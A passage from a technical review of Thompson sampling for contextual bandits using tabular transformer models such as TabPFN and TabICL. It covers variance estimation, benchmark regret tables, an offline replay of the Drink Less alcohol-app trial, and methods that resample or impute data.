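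The true mean is therefore approximately Gaussian with mean mₙ and variance V/n. The learner can estimate V by averaging i²(mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁)² over past steps.

If the prediction is just the average reward so far, then mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁ = (rᵢ − mᵢ₋₁)/i, and the estimate of V becomes the average squared prediction error, which is exactly τ² in SAU. With contexts, the two methods differ because a new row moves the prediction in context x only if that row is informative about x, so the variance can be larger in unusual contexts.

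*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) applied this idea to TabPFN, making a prediction from every prefix of a randomly shuffled table. With 10,000 rows, that takes about 10,000 passes, which is too slow for a bandit.

Tan and colleagues use only prefixes of 2, 4, 8, 16 rows and so on, which reduces the number of passes to 13. If tⱼ is the length of the j-th prefix after the first, Dⱼ is the movement since the previous prefix, and J is the number of movements, the estimate is

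V = (1/J) × Σ wⱼDⱼ², with wⱼ = tⱼtⱼ₋₁ / (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁).

Suppose the predictions after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 rows are 0.50, 0.70, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.60. The movements are 0.20, −0.15, 0.07 and −0.02, and the weights are 4, 8, 16 and 32. This gives V = 0.108, so the variance after 32 rows is 0.108/32 and the standard deviation is 0.058.

If the movements are Gaussian, a variance estimated from four of them is typically off by 71%, and one estimated from the 12 available after 10,000 rows is typically off by 41%. The coupling bound for PFN-TS is informative only if the variances are far more accurate than this.

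The learner also predicts from the longest stored prefix of the data rather than all of it. This lets it reuse stored computations, but it can ignore almost half of the rows. After 8,192 rows, new rewards have no effect on the draws until there are 16,384 rows.

TabICL only approximates Bayesian prediction, so the first step of the argument may fail. Tan and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to V if the systematic drift in the predictions fades fast enough and the movements behave regularly. In their tests on simulated data, nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean too rarely for linear rewards but close to 95% of the time for a nonlinear function. *TabMGP* also reports reliable uncertainty estimates from TabPFN in cases that current theory doesn't cover.

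### PFN-TS on synthetic tasks

Tan and colleagues compared seven methods on eight synthetic tasks, with 10,000 rounds and five runs each. PFN-TS had the best mean rank, 1.4. BFTS, which is Thompson sampling with a posterior over sums of decision trees, was second at 2.4. The table gives the mean regret on four of the tasks.

| Task | PFN-TS | BFTS | Linear Thompson sampling | Linear upper confidence bound | Neural Thompson Sampling |
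|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | 233 | 680 | 15,691 | 26,223 | 5,697 |
| Friedman, sparse, unrelated actions | 569 | 684 | 6,530 | 7,744 | 1,376 |
| Linear | 261 | 570 | 67 | 79 | 521 |
| Sums of trees | 51 | 51 | 301 | 274 | 198 |

PFN-TS had the lowest regret on all six versions of the Friedman task, which is named after a standard nonlinear test function. On the linear task, linear Thompson sampling had about a quarter of PFN-TS's regret. On the task made from trees, PFN-TS matched BFTS, whose prior was exactly right for that task.

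The large differences on the basic Friedman task are weak evidence about nonlinear learning, though, because action 2 is best in every context. Its expected reward is that of action 1 plus 5 sin(πx₁x₂), which is never negative, so a learner could ignore the contexts and always choose action 2. Always choosing action 1 loses 2.62 per round on average, or about 26,230 over the run, which is almost exactly the regret of the linear upper confidence bound rule.

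That rule got stuck because its settings give an untried action an estimate of 0 and a margin of about 1.3. Action 1 gives a reward of about 14, so the rule never tries action 2. The regret of linear Thompson sampling is consistent with three of its five runs getting stuck in the same way. PFN-TS and BFTS avoid this by trying each action five times at the start. The version with unrelated actions is a better test because the best action there depends on the context. On that task, PFN-TS had 17% less regret than BFTS.

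### PFN-TS on OpenML datasets

The next comparison used eight classification datasets from OpenML, again with up to 10,000 rounds and five runs. XGBoost is another method based on decision trees.

| Dataset | PFN-TS | BFTS | XGBoost Thompson sampling | Linear Thompson sampling | Neural Thompson Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1,499 | 1,549 | 1,560 | 1,785 | 2,985 |
| Covertype | 3,441 | 3,642 | 3,535 | 3,458 | 5,015 |
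| EEG Eye State | 626 | 2,271 | 2,113 | 3,649 | 4,978 |
| Gas Drift | 351 | 879 | 1,215 | 489 | 7,663 |
| Magic Telescope | 998 | 1,477 | 1,579 | 2,083 | 2,031 |
| Mushroom | 37 | 56 | 81 | 494 | 1,712 |
| Page Blocks | 296 | 272 | 306 | 351 | 412 |
| Shuttle | 681 | 108 | 183 | 640 | 429 |
| Mean rank of seven | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 6.4 |

PFN-TS came first on six datasets, although its lead on Covertype was negligible. It used the same settings throughout, while linear and Neural Thompson Sampling were each tuned.

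On Shuttle, PFN-TS had six times the regret of BFTS, and its results varied widely between runs. Most actions there earn nothing for many rounds. If an action has earned only zeros, its prediction may hardly change from one prefix to the next, so the estimated variance is close to zero and the learner stops trying the action. Resampling from a history that contains only failures has the same problem. Tan and colleagues suggest setting a minimum variance.

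Other experiments kept the same transformer but varied the decision rule. Sampling noisy rewards did much worse than sampling mean rewards. Greedy choice was sometimes competitive, but PFN-TS had lower regret on the harder tasks. A run of 10,000 rounds took a few hours on a high-end graphics card, or around one second per decision.

### The Drink Less trial

Drink Less is an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. In a 30-day trial with 349 participants at risk of hazardous drinking, each evening the app randomly chose to send no message (probability 0.4), a standard message (0.3) or one from a set of varied messages (0.3). The reward was 1 if the participant opened the app within an hour.

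Tan and colleagues replayed the 10,470 decisions in order. At each step, the learner proposed an action and received the reward only if the action matched the one taken in the trial, so it learned from roughly a third of the data. They used inverse propensity scoring to estimate how well each learner's choices would have worked, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rounds. No weight exceeded 3.3, so a few rare events could not dominate the estimate.

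By the end of the replay, PFN-TS had the highest estimated value of the methods tested, but it did worse than BFTS over shorter periods. Tan and colleagues attribute the slow start to poor variance estimates when an action has few trials. A slow start matters in a health trial where each person takes part for only a month. The reward measures whether people open the app, not whether they drink less.

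### Filling in the missing rewards

*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* gets its draws by simulating the rewards that the learner hasn't seen. The method first trains a sequence model on earlier tasks, such as previous days of news recommendation. In each round of a new task, the learner does the following:

1. It simulates the future contexts, whose distribution it is assumed to know.
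2. For each action, it simulates every missing reward one at a time, adding each simulated reward to the data for the next prediction.
3. It fits a decision rule to the completed table and takes the action that this rule recommends.

A single simulated reward is noisy, but the average of a long simulated sequence approximates a draw of the mean reward from its posterior. For example, if a story's click rate has a Beta(3, 4) posterior, the first simulated visit is a click with probability 3/7. The probability for the next visit is 4/8 after a click and 3/8 after no click. As the simulation continues, the share of clicks settles at a random value whose distribution is exactly Beta(3, 4). *TabMGP* uses a similar simulation with TabPFN for problems other than bandits.

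Fitting a rule to a complete table lets the designer include constraints, such as a budget or a fairness requirement. The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 500 rounds and ten actions, the learner simulates about 2.4 million rewards per task.

The regret bound for rewards between 0 and 1 adds a penalty per round of

√(2 × (ℓ(model) − ℓ(truth))),

where ℓ is the expected prediction loss summed over all actions and rounds. With ten actions and 500 rounds, the sum has 5,000 terms. If the model's loss is too high by just 0.0001 per prediction, the penalty is 1, the largest regret possible in a round. A model can therefore predict very well without getting a useful guarantee.

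The experiments averaged regret over 500 tasks of that size, in a synthetic setting and in one based on the MIND news data, with headlines as prior information. The method had significantly lower regret than greedy choice, epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and a softmax rule, all using the same sequence model. This is good evidence that the simulated draws themselves help, though a decaying ε would have been a stronger baseline. The method also beat linear Thompson sampling and a linear upper confidence bound rule, but unlike the method, these had not learned from earlier tasks. PFN-TS does not need data from earlier tasks.

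### Resampling the table

Gupta, Tavker and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrap-Conditioned Action Selection with Tabular Foundation Models*, found a simpler way to get varied predictions from TabPFN or TabICL. In each round, the learner bootstraps its log by resampling the rows with replacement, gives the resampled table to the transformer without retraining it, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

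The method was tested on eight classification datasets over ten runs. With TabICL, its regret was 2,993 on Isolet, a spoken-letter task with 26 actions, compared with 4,387 for Neural Thompson Sampling. On Mushroom, its regret was 38, compared with 130 for bootstrapped networks trained from scratch.

Most of this advantage comes from the transformer and not from the exploration. The next table compares three ways of choosing actions with TabPFN.

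| Dataset | Greedy | Sampling by predicted reward | Resampled table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 2,887 | 2,761 | 2,752 |
| Isolet | 3,777 | 3,589 | 3,575 |
| Letter | 4,481 | 4,342 | 4,074 |
| MNIST | 1,793 | 1,654 | 1,453 |
| Mushroom | 36 | 40 | 39 |
| Shuttle | 88 | 94 | 106 |

Greedy choice with TabPFN already beats Neural Thompson Sampling on Isolet. Resampling clearly reduces regret only on Letter and MNIST, by 9% and 19%. The differences on Covertype and Isolet are less than two standard errors, and resampling does worse than greedy choice on Shuttle. The difference is below 1% on the remaining datasets, Adult and Magic Telescope.

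Results for the same baseline also vary a lot between papers. On Mushroom with 8,124 rounds, Neural Thompson Sampling had a regret of 115 in its own paper, 252 in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, and 1,712 in Tan and colleagues'. A new method's lead over Neural Thompson Sampling may depend heavily on how well the baseline was tuned.

On Isolet, a round took 4.0 seconds with TabPFN and 1.1 with TabICL, compared with 0.6 for Neural Thompson Sampling. Using only the 2,000 past rounds most similar to the current context reduced the TabPFN and TabICL times to 1.5 and 0.65 seconds, with about the same regret. Gupta and colleagues do not give a regret bound, and they note that plain resampling can have linear regret in a bandit without contexts.

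### Separate draws lose correlations

Neural Thompson Sampling, SAU and PFN-TS all draw each action's reward separately, so the draws don't reflect any uncertainty that the actions share. In the earlier example of two adverts with a shared unknown component, separate draws pick the worse one in 36% of rounds. With nine worse adverts instead of one, they pick the best advert in only about 20% of rounds.

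The loss shrinks as the learner gathers data on the shared component. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of picking the worse of two adverts falls from 36% to about 7% after 100 rounds. The regret bound for Neural Thompson Sampling also holds with separate draws, so regret can still be sublinear. But with many actions or constantly changing contexts, the learner may waste many rounds on actions it could already have ruled out.

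PFN-TS can keep a separate table for each action or put all actions in one table, with a code to identify the action. With separate tables, drawing each action's reward separately is appropriate if the actions are unrelated. A joint table lets data about one action improve the predictions for others, but makes the prediction errors correlated. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a fully Bayesian method would then draw all the rewards together, and they call their joint-table version a heuristic. Their regret bound covers only separate tables. The imputation method similarly assumes that the rewards of different actions are independent given the contexts and the prior information.

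Resampling a joint table avoids the problem, because all K predictions come from the same resampled data. PFN-TS could also preserve the correlations without any extra passes through the transformer. With a joint table, the predictions for all actions move over the same prefixes. If s is the length of the last prefix, the learner could draw one standard normal number zⱼ per movement and add

Σⱼ zⱼ × √(wⱼ/(J × s)) × Dⱼ(a)

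to the prediction for each action a, using the same zⱼ for all actions. Each draw would have the same variance as before, but actions whose predictions had moved together would also have draws that moved together. In the advert example, the shared component would then cancel, and the learner would always choose the better advert.
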